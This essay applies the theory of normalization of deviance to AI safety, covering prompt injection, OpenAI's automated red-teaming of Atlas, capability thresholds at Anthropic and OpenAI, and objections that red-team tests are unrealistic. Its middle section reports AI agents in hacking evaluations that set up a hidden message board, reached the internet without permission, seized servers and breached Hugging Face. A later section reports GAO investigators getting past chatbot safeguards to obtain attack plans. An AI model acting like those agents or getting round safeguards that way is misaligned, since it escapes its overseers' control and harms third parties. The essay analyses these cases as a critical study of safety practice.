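Software engineers have already solved a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. The standard fix is to pass the form's contents to the database separately from the command, so that the database can never treat them as one. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why language models have no equivalent fix. A language model receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train it to prioritize the real instructions, but nothing in its design makes it follow them over the email. David C therefore thinks there may never be a complete fix.

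Rehberger complained that vendors document this weakness and release their products anyway. In passages quoted by Willison (2025), he described companies that let models act on untrusted text, find that it usually goes well, and then drop human checks because "it worked last time." They "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security," he wrote. People in aviation security likewise concluded from a decade without hijackings that their security was robust. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, wondered whether anyone would care before an attack caused real economic harm and made headlines.

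OpenAI's handling of Atlas closely followed the early steps of Vaughan's cycle. OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that several researchers then showed how a few words hidden in a Google Doc could change the agent's behavior. In December, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that the agent "expands the security threat surface," but it kept the product on the market. NASA also documented the O-ring erosion before accepting it, so OpenAI's candor is not evidence against normalization.

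The comparison is weaker for OpenAI's response to its findings. The company trained a language model to attack the agent. This automated red team could try an attack in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the attack before finalizing it. The attacking model learned to steer the agent through harmful tasks of dozens or hundreds of steps, using some strategies that neither OpenAI's human red team nor outsiders had reported. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent to resist these attacks and released it to all Atlas users. A company reassured by a clean record would have had little reason to do this. But OpenAI did not publish how often attacks succeeded before or after the update, so outsiders cannot tell whether the remaining risk is small.

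Because there is no complete fix, David C recommends containing the damage with ordinary software rules that restrict what an agent can do, whatever text the model produces. For example, an agent reading a stranger's email should have no more access than its owner would give that stranger. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may be a poor use for a language model. He thanks Rehberger for discussions, and their positions are compatible, since a developer can reasonably release a product with an unfixable weakness if its design limits what an attacker gains.

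Without such limits, better resistance is not enough, because an attacker can make up for a lower success rate with more attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)^n. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Cutting the rate to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts bring it back to 63%. A tenfold improvement may therefore not be enough to protect a bank account from an attacker who can send email cheaply.

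OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams, which also never go away. The Decoder objected that people can learn to recognize scams, but only the developer can fix a technical flaw, so the comparison either shifts responsibility to users or makes the flaw seem acceptable. The charge of shifting responsibility is only partly fair, because OpenAI advised users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible but also worked to harden the product. The charge of making the flaw seem acceptable is closer to Vaughan's concern, since calling a flaw permanent can discourage people from asking whether a particular product should have it.

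Vaughan's theory also assumes that an organization departs from its own standard, as NASA did with the O-rings. The rule that software should keep data separate from commands comes from the security profession, and language models have never satisfied it. Normalization therefore describes the software industry's acceptance of these products better than it describes a change inside any one AI company.

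It is unclear whether the headline case Willison was waiting for has arrived. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that hackers used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool, and one of the cryptocurrency exchange's internal AI tools. The theft shows that such AI tools are worth attacking, but it does not confirm Rehberger's warning, because hackers can misuse an AI tool without prompt injection.

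### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. The models ran as agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. Between July 11 and 13, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a model OpenAI built for internal research and did not intend to release.

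There had been warning signs for more than six weeks. In a technical report published on August 26, OpenAI gave the following sequence.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who saw it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent used an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team | Training and testing continued |
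| June 27 | Agents scanned OpenAI's research network | Responders, after an alert from a monitoring tool; they traced the scan to a hacking evaluation and the message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
| July 4–6 | Heavy agent activity brought down an internal server | Incident responders, who found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took the server offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it |
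| July 7 | Hacking evaluations resumed | | |
| July 8 | Agents regained internet access and set up a new message board | Nobody at OpenAI until later | None |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which disclosed a breach on July 16 | On July 17, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | Agents took over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure | OpenAI's security staff, after another alert | OpenAI stopped the evaluations, recognized its models' role and told Hugging Face |

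OpenAI has not explained the decision of June 27. Staff may have thought that scanning a network was normal in an evaluation that asked agents to hack. That would have been a reasonable view of the scan alone, but the responders had also found a message board that the agents were not supposed to have.

The restart on July 7 is easier to understand. OpenAI's staff had found a security hole, blocked it and reported it to the company that made the server software. They had not realized that agents from separate tests were cooperating. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or its significance at the time, although one team had seen it in May and responders had identified it in June. This looks like Vaughan's structural secrecy, since there is no sign that anyone hid the information.

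The agents' written reasoning also contained warnings. One agent that declined to take part described the activity on the message board as "clearly infrastructure hacking." OpenAI already used automated monitors to read such reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. The company says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

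OpenAI found a further sign when it reviewed old training runs after the incident. During one run, agents had increasingly probed systems outside their assigned tasks, especially when the intended tools did not work, and had sometimes received a reward for succeeding this way, which made the behavior more likely to recur. This partly resembles normalization of deviance, but here a training process reinforced the models' behavior, while in Vaughan's account managers' judgment shifts.

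OpenAI's technical report conceded that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." The summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), said "should have," which admits fault. The summary also blamed weaknesses in how staff had responded to early signs and passed them on.

On June 27, staff let the evaluation keep running because they saw no need to stop it. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also specifying who can stop a run and who can approve its restart.

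The early part of this history depends on OpenAI's own account. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI asked two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, which excluded the May sighting and the June 27 decision. OpenAI's account is probably reliable where it embarrasses the company, but it does not explain the most important decision. More may emerge, since Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and other states have asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Sabin also reported that Anthropic and Meta had said their models had hacked real systems during tests, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI.

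Normalization may explain only part of the breach. OpenAI had decided in advance that these agents should not communicate with one another or roam the internet. The agents broke both limits in May, and the work continued. These violations were clearer than some of the ambiguous damage NASA accepted. But NASA's standards slipped over several years, as many of the same people reviewed the same joint. At OpenAI, different people saw different signs within a few weeks, and there is no evidence that anyone declared the message board acceptable or adopted a new limit. The June 27 decision could be an early stage of normalization, but the July restart looks more like a failure of communication. A shared record of earlier incidents would have done more to prevent the restart than a stricter attitude to risk.

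### Anthropic's thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of model ability that, under a developer's safety policy, is meant to trigger stronger safeguards or a pause. The developer sets this limit before seeing test results, whereas NASA revised its limits on O-ring damage after seeing results. A developer can still undermine a threshold by weakening the required response or by being slow to recognize that a model has reached it.

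In February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, dropped its commitments to pause under certain conditions even if its competitors did not. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that critics cited this decision when they called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" in November.

A serious argument for dropping such promises is that if one developer stops and the others continue, dangerous models may arrive almost as soon, from companies that take less care. But this argument does not show that the models or their safeguards have become any safer, and it also applied when Anthropic first made the promise, since it had competitors then too. The company may have learned since then that others would not follow its example. That would be a real reason to reconsider and accept more risk, but not evidence that the risk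 had fallen.

The timing leaves it unclear whether this was drift. Anthropic changed the consequences months before it announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, whereas NASA raised its limits after damage had exceeded them. But a developer can see a threshold approaching. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led under 1% of the company's AI research and development work in February and 26% in August. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figures, but the increase was large.

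The research threshold is met if AI has sped up progress by enough or is expected to. On November 5, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. On November 10, Anthropic disclosed in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on expected progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models."

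Anthropic's case most resembles NASA's in the August report. An official risk report that understates the pace of research could reassure its readers much as the one-page O-ring chart reassured NASA headquarters. But the understatement could also be an ordinary error, since the pace was changing within months. Telling the two apart would require knowing what Anthropic's staff believed in August.

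What happened next fits Vaughan's theory less well. Anthropic gave METR, an outside evaluator, access to internal data, and METR published an unwelcome conclusion. Anthropic then declared the threshold met without waiting for proof from current models, which is the cautious way to apply a rule that covers expected progress. Its wording may be consistent with METR's findings, because METR's estimate covered only well-specified tasks.

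Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgment. The February change also gave Anthropic more discretion. When the company announced on November 30 that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, it was no longer bound by its earlier promises about when it had to stop or what it had to show before resuming.

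### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI uses the rating "Critical" for very dangerous hacking ability. After the Hugging Face breach, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that AI safety experts saw the incident as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached this level. About a month later, OpenAI wrote that its upcoming Astra-class models "may have cyber-critical capabilities."

By then the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behavior, on its latest models intended for release. It put more work into securing its research systems and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also required automated monitoring of Astra-class models' reasoning whenever they used tools, including in everyday internal use.

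OpenAI later gave both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra the Critical rating for cyber capability, and people outside the company can now use both. On December 1, the UK government's AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, which GPT-5.6 Sol had never managed. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, but the institute still thought the result supported OpenAI's rating.

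The threshold seems to have partly worked here. OpenAI did not redefine a dangerous ability as harmless, and it tightened its controls while it was still unsure whether Astra had reached the threshold. Releasing a model rated Critical is not necessarily normalization, because a threshold can be meant to require stronger safeguards before release. The institute ran its tests with the safeguards off, so the results show what the models could do without protection, but not how well the safeguards work. Judging the releases would require adversarial tests of the safeguards, with a pass mark that OpenAI had chosen before seeing the results.

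Safety standards would be more likely to drift if OpenAI used Astra as the baseline for its next model. Suppose a developer accepts any new model that is at most 20% more dangerous than the last, on some agreed scale. After ten releases, the accepted danger could be about six times the original level (1.2^10), even though no single step looked alarming. A fixed threshold prevents this, as long as the developer does not move it whenever a model gets close.

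### When revising a threshold is learning

Developers have good reasons to revise thresholds. They wrote many thresholds before anyone knew what the models could do, and a badly chosen test can measure the wrong thing. For instance, a model might pass a hacking test by looking up the answers. If the developer discovers this and replaces the test, the new threshold may be better even if fewer models reach it.

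As with the O-rings, loosening a safety limit is more likely to reflect learning than normalization of deviance if the evidence for the change could have counted against it. A red team's failure to break a developer's safeguards would be evidence of this kind, but the absence of a disaster with earlier models would not. If a developer loosens a limit because competitors are catching up, it should describe the change as a decision to take more risk, not as an improvement in measurement.

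OpenAI may eventually have to decide whether to relax its new 30-minute rule. Tests that ask models to hack will probably produce many false alarms, and each pause takes up researchers' time. If investigators examined 300 alerts of one type and found them all harmless, they could be fairly confident that fewer than about 1% of such alerts were real, as long as future alerts resembled past ones. That would be a good reason to relax the rule for that type, but a few quiet months in which responders dismissed 300 alerts without investigating them would not be.

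## The objection that the test was unrealistic

The objection that real attackers or conditions would differ is partly true of every adversarial test, because testers mean no harm and stop when told to. The strength of the objection depends on how much a particular difference should lower confidence in the result.

### Four forms of the objection

| Complaint | Reasoning | What would help settle it |
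|---|---|---|
| The testers knew too much | Real attackers would not have the design documents or know the procedures | Evidence of what spies, former employees and public sources could already supply |
| The testers were too skilled | Few real attackers could do the same | A repeat of the test by people without special training |
| The testers had artificial access | The organization let them past a barrier that would stop a real attacker | A separate test of that barrier |
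| The testers broke the rules of the exercise | They used a tactic that the exercise excluded or that the enemy would not choose | Evidence that something outside the exercise would stop an attacker from using it |

The FAA raised the last complaint about the red team's tests at Frankfurt.

Tests also differ from attacks in ways that favor the defender. Testers work to a deadline, obey the law and stay away from systems that are too important to risk. Someone who considers only the testers' advantages will underestimate the danger of a real attack.

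### How much an unrealistic test still proves

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows what the objection can and cannot do:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds here are the probability that a system is weak divided by the probability that it is sound. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a break-in if the system is weak divided by the chance of one if it is sound.

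Suppose a manager thinks a system is equally likely to be weak or sound. If testers would break into a weak system 90% of the time and a sound one 10% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 9, and a break-in raises the probability that the system is weak from 50% to 90%. Now suppose the manager is right that the testers had big advantages, and they would have broken into even a sound system 60% of the time. The ratio falls to 1.5 and the probability to 60%. The objection removes most of the evidence's force, but the manager should still be more worried than before the test.

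| Kind of test | Chance of beating a weak system | Chance of beating a sound system | Likelihood ratio | Belief in weakness after a break-in, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% |
| Generous to the testers | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Rigged for the testers | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |
| Crude attack with simple tools | 50% | 1% | 50 | 98% |

Only a rigged test gives no evidence about whether a system is sound. A crude attack that succeeds is the most informative, because a sound system would almost always have stopped it. Successes in tests that favor the attacker can also add up. If five independent break-ins were each 1.5 times as likely against a flawed system as against a sound one, together they would raise the probability that the system is flawed from 50% to about 88%.

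A manager with good grounds for confidence in a system can reasonably remain unconvinced by one test. Someone who starts out 95% sure that a system is sound should still think it is sound after a fair test breaks it, but should be only about 68% sure.

When testers are given an account inside the network, their success rate covers only the steps after that point. The chance that a real attack succeeds is that rate multiplied by the chance that an enemy gets such an account. If testers succeed 90% of the time from inside and an enemy has a 20% chance of getting in, the attack works 18% of the time, which may be tolerable for a payroll system but not for a missile.

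The objection also applies much more to estimates of how often attacks would succeed than to the specific weaknesses testers find. For example, a factory password left on a machine works no matter who enters it.

### GAO's 2018 report on weapon systems

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) describes how the Pentagon's new weapons fared against the Pentagon's own hackers. GAO read test reports on selected systems from 2012 to 2017 and interviewed officials from all the military test organizations and from the National Security Agency, which helps protect military systems. It also interviewed officials from nine major weapons programs, but it chose the programs for variety, so the interviews can't show how common any opinion was. GAO didn't name the weapons, for reasons of secrecy, and it warned that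 programs might fix some of the weaknesses before the weapons entered service.

Testers had found weaknesses that could cause a mission to fail in nearly every major program that went through operational testing in those years. A team of two got into one system in an hour and took full control within a day. Several programs had installed commercial software without changing the default password, so testers looked it up on the internet. One team made a message appear on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

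Operators often failed to notice the testers. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately making noise. When testers rebooted a system to imitate an attack, its operators suspected nothing because it crashed so often. Another system's intrusion alarm correctly detected the testers, but nobody paid attention because it was always red.

Officials in one program questioned these results, complaining that testers had received more information and access than an enemy would have. Officials in another objected that testers had asked for details of the system's design, and thought a test was unrealistic if the program office had to point out the problem areas. The NSA and the test organizations dismissed both complaints. They answered that real adversaries do not face the testers' limits on time and money, and that giving testers information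 lets them simulate a moderately or highly capable attacker who has had time to collect it.

The objection that the test was unrealistic is weaker if the enemy is a foreign state. Most of the tests lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours, whereas a state could spend months or years on the same target. Testers also tended to portray attackers from the lower three of the Pentagon's four tiers, which run from "nascent" to "moderate." They generally left industrial control systems alone, though a ship may use these to run its engines, and in one case they could not touch a contractor's network that the weapon depended on. A break-in under those limits is closer to a successful crude attack than to a success in a test that favored the attackers.

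The officials' complaint also cannot explain many of the break-ins, since an attacker can look up a default password without secret design documents. The complaint would be stronger for one system that kept out remote users but not insiders or people with physical access. The risk to that system depends on whether an enemy could recruit a crew member or get someone aboard. GAO did not match the complaints to particular tests, so some officials may have been right about their own.

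In The Intercept's *"An Entire Generation" of American Weapons Is Wide Open to Hackers*, Cristina Chaplain, a director at GAO, offered an explanation for the officials' confidence. She said the armed services had assumed that weapons built in secret and kept apart from other systems were almost secure for that reason alone. To someone who thinks this, giving a tester the design documents removes the main defense before the test begins. Cryptographers have worked from the opposite assumption since the 19th century, designing ciphers to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything except the key. Secrecy does slow attackers down, but a program office may not find out when its secrets have been lost. GAO cited the hackers who stole the personnel records of millions of federal employees and were inside the government's networks for at least 14 months.

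One system's program office had corrected only one of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment, and the next test team used the same vulnerabilities to take control of the system. Officials said they had found a solution but no one had put it in place, which they blamed on contractor error. They had evidently believed the first test. The failure came between deciding on the fix and making it, so a more realistic test would not have helped.

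### Weapons testing since 2018

The Pentagon responded to its critics partly by testing more. GAO's follow-up report, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021), found that selected programs had done or planned more cybersecurity tests during development than earlier programs had. But of the five programs' contracts it reviewed, three had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon signed them. A contractor has to deliver only what the contract specifies, so an official who accepts a test result may still be unable to make the contractor fix the weapon. In 2022 the Army issued guidance on writing cybersecurity requirements into contracts. The Navy was still drafting its own in March 2024.

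The most recent results come from the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). According to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), six of the 12 systems it assessed for survivability that year could keep working under attack, compared with 40 of 132 (30%) in the previous nine years. The shortfalls were mainly in cybersecurity. With only 12 systems in the sample, the improvement may be luck. If the true rate were still 30%, six or more would pass about 12% of the time.

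DOT&E also sends teams to military sites to see whether an intruder could physically get in and use that access to reach the computers. In fiscal 2025 it ran nine such missions, and the teams found weaknesses at multiple facilities that could enable a cyberattack. These findings make it harder to dismiss a test on the grounds that the testers started inside the building, though they don't show how likely a spy would be to succeed.

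The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, also complains that tests are unrealistic, but many of its complaints are that they are easier on systems than real attackers would be. In fiscal 2025 it judged testing fully adequate for only 16 of 26 systems, and the limitations it listed included networks that cyber testers were not allowed to touch. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* for fiscal 2019 warned of a widening gap between the Pentagon's red teams and the hackers of hostile states. Three years later the office still lacked enough staff and money to imitate such attackers well. The shortage may get worse. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's finding that staff cuts since May 2025 have limited how broadly and deeply the office can oversee weapons tests.

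### The TSA's "super-terrorists"

In 2015, auditors working for John Roth, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, tried to get mock explosives and weapons past TSA checkpoints at eight airports of different sizes. The TSA, which is part of the department, had run American airport screening for more than a decade. Screeners missed 67 of 70 items, according to an unnamed law enforcement official cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Red Team agents use disguises, ingenuity to expose TSA vulnerabilities* (2015). The TSA classified the results, so Roth could not discuss the details in public, but in testimony to senators he called them "disappointing and troubling."

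If the leaked figure is right, screeners caught about 4% of the items. With seventy tests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 12%.

The Washington Times (2015) reported that Homeland Security officials implied the tests did not reflect real life because the testers had special training in getting around security. The Los Angeles Times story opened by recalling that John Pistole, a former head of the TSA, had once described the testers as "super-terrorists." Pistole did use the phrase in March 2013, but he was describing the TSA's own red team. He told Congress that its members knew exactly what the screening technology could do and could hide things in ways that even the best terrorists could not.

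Roth's testers were ordinary auditors. He told the Senate so in June 2015, and the Los Angeles Times printed a correction explaining that no red team had been involved. That November, he told a House panel that the testers had "no specialized training or skill," as Naylor (2015) reported for NPR. The confusion is partly the department's fault, because its secretary, Jeh Johnson, had used the term "Red Team" in a news release about the tests.

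Pistole's description is a fair objection to some uses of the TSA's own tests. In 2013 a TSA official wrote that testers often made them "as difficult as possible," according to Good Morning America. Such tests help find weak points, but their failure rate overstates how often an average attacker would succeed. But the 2015 results suggest that the overstatement was small. Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reported that Roth told Congress his results had not surprised the TSA because its internal tests had shown much the same. If auditors without training get weapons through about as often as experts do, the experts' skill does not explain the failures.

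Even without Roth's correction, the testers' skill would have had to make a very large difference. If screeners caught 90% of what ordinary attackers carried, an ordinary attacker's odds of getting through would be 1 to 9. The testers' odds were about 22 to 1, so their training would have had to multiply the odds by about 200. Auditors are less likely than terrorists to look nervous, since they face no serious consequences if caught, but it is hard to believe that this could increase the odds 200-fold.

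The objection does not seem to have delayed the response. Within 24 hours of receiving preliminary results, Johnson called in the TSA's leaders and ordered a plan to correct the problems, according to testimony quoted in Techdirt's *TSA*. He later reassigned the agency's acting head and ordered new screening procedures, retraining for every screener and new tests of the equipment. An organization can publicly play down a result that it takes seriously, so a press statement is weak evidence of what its managers believe.

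### Experiments on unwelcome evidence

*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), by the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, tested whether people look harder for flaws in evidence they dislike. Of the 48 students who took part, half supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other finding that it did not. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighboring states with and without it.

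The researchers switched which method went with which result, so the methods themselves could not explain any difference in the ratings. Both groups rated the study that agreed with them as better conducted and more convincing. A student who thought the before-and-after comparison was sound when it supported their view would probably have found it flawed if it had contradicted that view.

Some of this is reasonable, and Lord, Ross and Lepper accepted that people should be more skeptical of a study that contradicts something they have good grounds to believe. But the students also said their views had become stronger, which is harder to defend. Two equally good studies with opposite results should roughly cancel out, since a likelihood ratio of 9 followed by one of 1/9 leaves the odds unchanged. Later researchers who measured attitudes directly, instead of asking people how their views had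 changed, found this strengthening less consistently than they found the biased ratings.

Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied how people respond to bad news about their own health in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). Students used a paper strip to test their saliva for an enzyme deficiency that the researchers had made up. The strip never changed color. The researchers had told some students that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. The students with the bad result waited longer before accepting that the test was over and were more likely to test themselves again. In another version of the experiment, students with the bad result also rated the test as less accurate and thought of more things, such as an unusual diet or poor sleep, that might have affected the result.

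The participants were students, not managers, and a bad result may have surprised them more than a good one, which is a legitimate reason to check it. The error was that the other students accepted good news from the same strip of paper too easily, not that some students tested again. Managers can make the same error by examining a failed test closely and accepting a pass with little scrutiny.

GAO found that some Pentagon officials complained that tests were unrealistic, while others were sure their systems were secure although nobody had tested them. Officials at one agency could not point to any test results and instead listed the security controls they had installed. Such a list is a much less realistic guide to what happens in an attack than a test, even one in which the testers know more than a real attacker would.

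### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002 the American military held Millennium Challenge, a war game that Congress had ordered. It took two years to prepare, cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members in computer simulations and live maneuvers. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) reconstructs the game from the official report and interviews with most of the senior officials involved.

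The game was set in 2007. A blue team of 350 people played the United States, and a red team of 90 played an adversary that most participants took to be Iraq or Iran. The Joint Forces Command ran the game. Its head, General Buck Kernan, chose the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper to lead the red team, partly because he thought Van Riper was devious. Kernan said publicly that the red team would be free to win.

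The blue team opened with an ultimatum demanding surrender. Van Riper assumed an attack would follow, so he struck first. His forces fired missiles from land, from commercial ships and from low-flying planes that kept radio silence, while speedboats packed with explosives rushed the fleet. The barrage overwhelmed the fleet's defenses and sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in five or ten minutes by Van Riper's estimate.

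Kernan had the simulated ships refloated. Later the controllers forbade the red team to shoot at the aircraft bringing in troops and ordered it to place its air defenses in the open, where the blue team could easily destroy them. When Van Riper complained, Kernan told him, "You are playing out of character." Van Riper stepped down as commander six days into the game, and the blue team then achieved most of its objectives.

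Van Riper called the exercise a sham intended to prove what its organizers wanted to prove, but Kernan had a stronger case than that suggests. Real paratroopers and Marines had given up their normal training to take part, and they had only a 36-hour window to land. Kernan said he had little choice but to continue, since stopping when the ships sank would have cost the military the chance to practice the rest. Van Riper was also a known critic of the ideas the exercise was meant to test, and he set out to discredit them. In addition, the ships sank in a single run of a simulation, which can show that an attack might work but not how often it would.

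These are good reasons to refloat the ships, but not to ignore the attack. The complaint that the real enemy would never have done this is the weakest part of Kernan's case. A government facing an ultimatum it cannot accept has an obvious motive to strike first, and Zenko records no evidence from Kernan that a real enemy would have held back. The blue team's commander, Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, did not share the objection. He said that Van Riper had "sunk my damn navy" and had done exactly what a red team should. Bell later set up at least 20 red teams.

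The game did become too unrealistic to prove anything after the red team lost its freedom to fight back. The command's own report, which the public did not see for ten years, acknowledged that controllers had constrained the red team until "the end state was scripted." If the blue team was going to win whether or not its new methods worked, its victory was no evidence that they did. Yet senior officials told the press that the exercise had validated all 11 major concepts it tested. They had set aside the sinking as unrealistic but accepted a more artificial victory, in which the red team was constrained and the blue team had weapons, including an airborne laser, that the Pentagon did not expect to field until well after 2007.

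People who took part still disagree about whether the exercise was worth the money. *Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015), co-written by Gary Anderson, who had been on the red team, treats it as an example of how not to run a war game. Zenko thinks it was highly useful because it exposed how unreliable the new concepts were. Both judgments can be right, since the useful part came in the first few days.

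Kernan could have met the needs of the live troops and still learned more from the attack. The fleet was simulated, so after the landing his staff could have rerun the opening several times, with a more cautious enemy in some runs and a fleet that expected an attack in others. If the ships had survived most of those runs, he would have had evidence for his objection.

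## Disputes over whether AI safety tests are realistic

Objections to AI tests should be unusually easy to check. A developer that doubts a test of its AI model can usually repeat it within days, because the model is software that the developer controls. General Kernan, by contrast, would have needed staff and computer time to rerun the opening of his war game.

### GAO's covert tests of four AI platforms

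In the spring of 2026, the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested whether someone could get help from commercial AI with a terrorist attack. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in November, covers the four most used platforms as of April: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. GAO randomly assigned two of them to a scenario about an explosive device meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid. The companies did not know about the tests. GAO tested each platform once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), and did not reveal which platform gave which result.

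*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the procedure GAO used to test four AI platforms. The investigators posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They started on free accounts and later paid for higher usage limits on three of the platforms. Their first prompts, prepared from published research, failed on all four. They then improvised based on each platform's answers. GAO had decided beforehand to end a test once the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

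All four platforms produced such information in less than 12 hours. Every platform's safeguards responded at some point, for example by refusing a request or removing material, but GAO got around them with what it called common techniques.

GAO then checked whether the information was viable, which it defined as meaning that someone could probably carry out an attack planned with it. Investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and an official at an association of electric companies, and visited places the platforms had suggested. They built nothing and, for reasons of safety and time, did not verify every step. The site visits turned up some errors, such as roads in the wrong place (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). An attacker who scouted the location could notice and correct such mistakes, as the investigators did.

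The tests do not show how well a real beginner would have done. The investigators were posing as novices, and the failure of their prepared prompts suggests that their skill at improvising mattered. GAO noted that the time needed could vary with the user's experience.

GAO's four tests also do not measure how much AI helped. In the public summary of *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but reports that the platforms assembled it within hours rather than weeks or months. All four tests used AI, so GAO had no comparison group working with only a search engine. A government deciding how much danger AI adds would want that comparison. It matters less for judging the safeguards, because the platforms were supposed to withhold this help even if a patient person could find the same facts in a library.

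### What the companies replied

All four companies sent GAO written comments, which it printed with the report.

| Company | Reply |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, and said it took the finding seriously. Said it could not verify GAO's findings, and disputed the comparison between models. |
| Google | Said GAO had tested earlier models and that it continues to improve them. |
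| OpenAI | Welcomed the opportunity to reply and acknowledged that it had more to do. |
| SpaceXAI | Said it was still working to make each new model safer than the last. |

Anthropic was right about the comparison, because with one test per platform and two different scenarios, any difference between platforms could have come from the scenario or from luck. But GAO withheld the platforms' names from its results, and its main finding, that all four failed, does not depend on ranking them.

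Anthropic's complaint about verification is also partly justified. GAO withheld its prompts and the most dangerous answers from the public, and a company that cannot see a conversation will struggle to fix the weakness it revealed. However, ABC News reported that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request. Difficulty in checking a result does not make it less likely to be true, but it is a reason to ask for the evidence or run a similar test.

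FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) also quotes Anthropic as saying that it designs its safeguards "on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated", so it uses several layers. This could be a good answer to GAO, since a later layer might still catch a tester who gets past a model's refusals. One company suspended GAO's covert account, but only after testing ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing, and Brinsa notes that GAO could not tell whether those deletions were safeguards or errors. By then the investigators already had the information. A layer that acts that late protects the public only if the company also alerts someone who can stop the attack.

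### Three responses out of 325

According to Brinsa, OpenAI's letter gave a much more reassuring failure rate of 0.9%. The company had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses to GAO and counted three that fell short of its current policy expectations.

Kevin Walsh, a director at GAO, described a similar breakdown from a company he did not name. Of more than 300 prompts, about a third led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to something less harmful than what the investigators had asked for. "That's almost showing off their safeguards, right?" he said in an interview, FedScoop reported. He added that the investigators had still obtained the information they wanted.

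GAO's result and OpenAI's count can both be accurate, because they use different units.

| Unit | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| One response from ChatGPT, by OpenAI's count | 3 of 325 | 0.9% |
| One test of ChatGPT, with many prompts | 1 of 1 | 100% |
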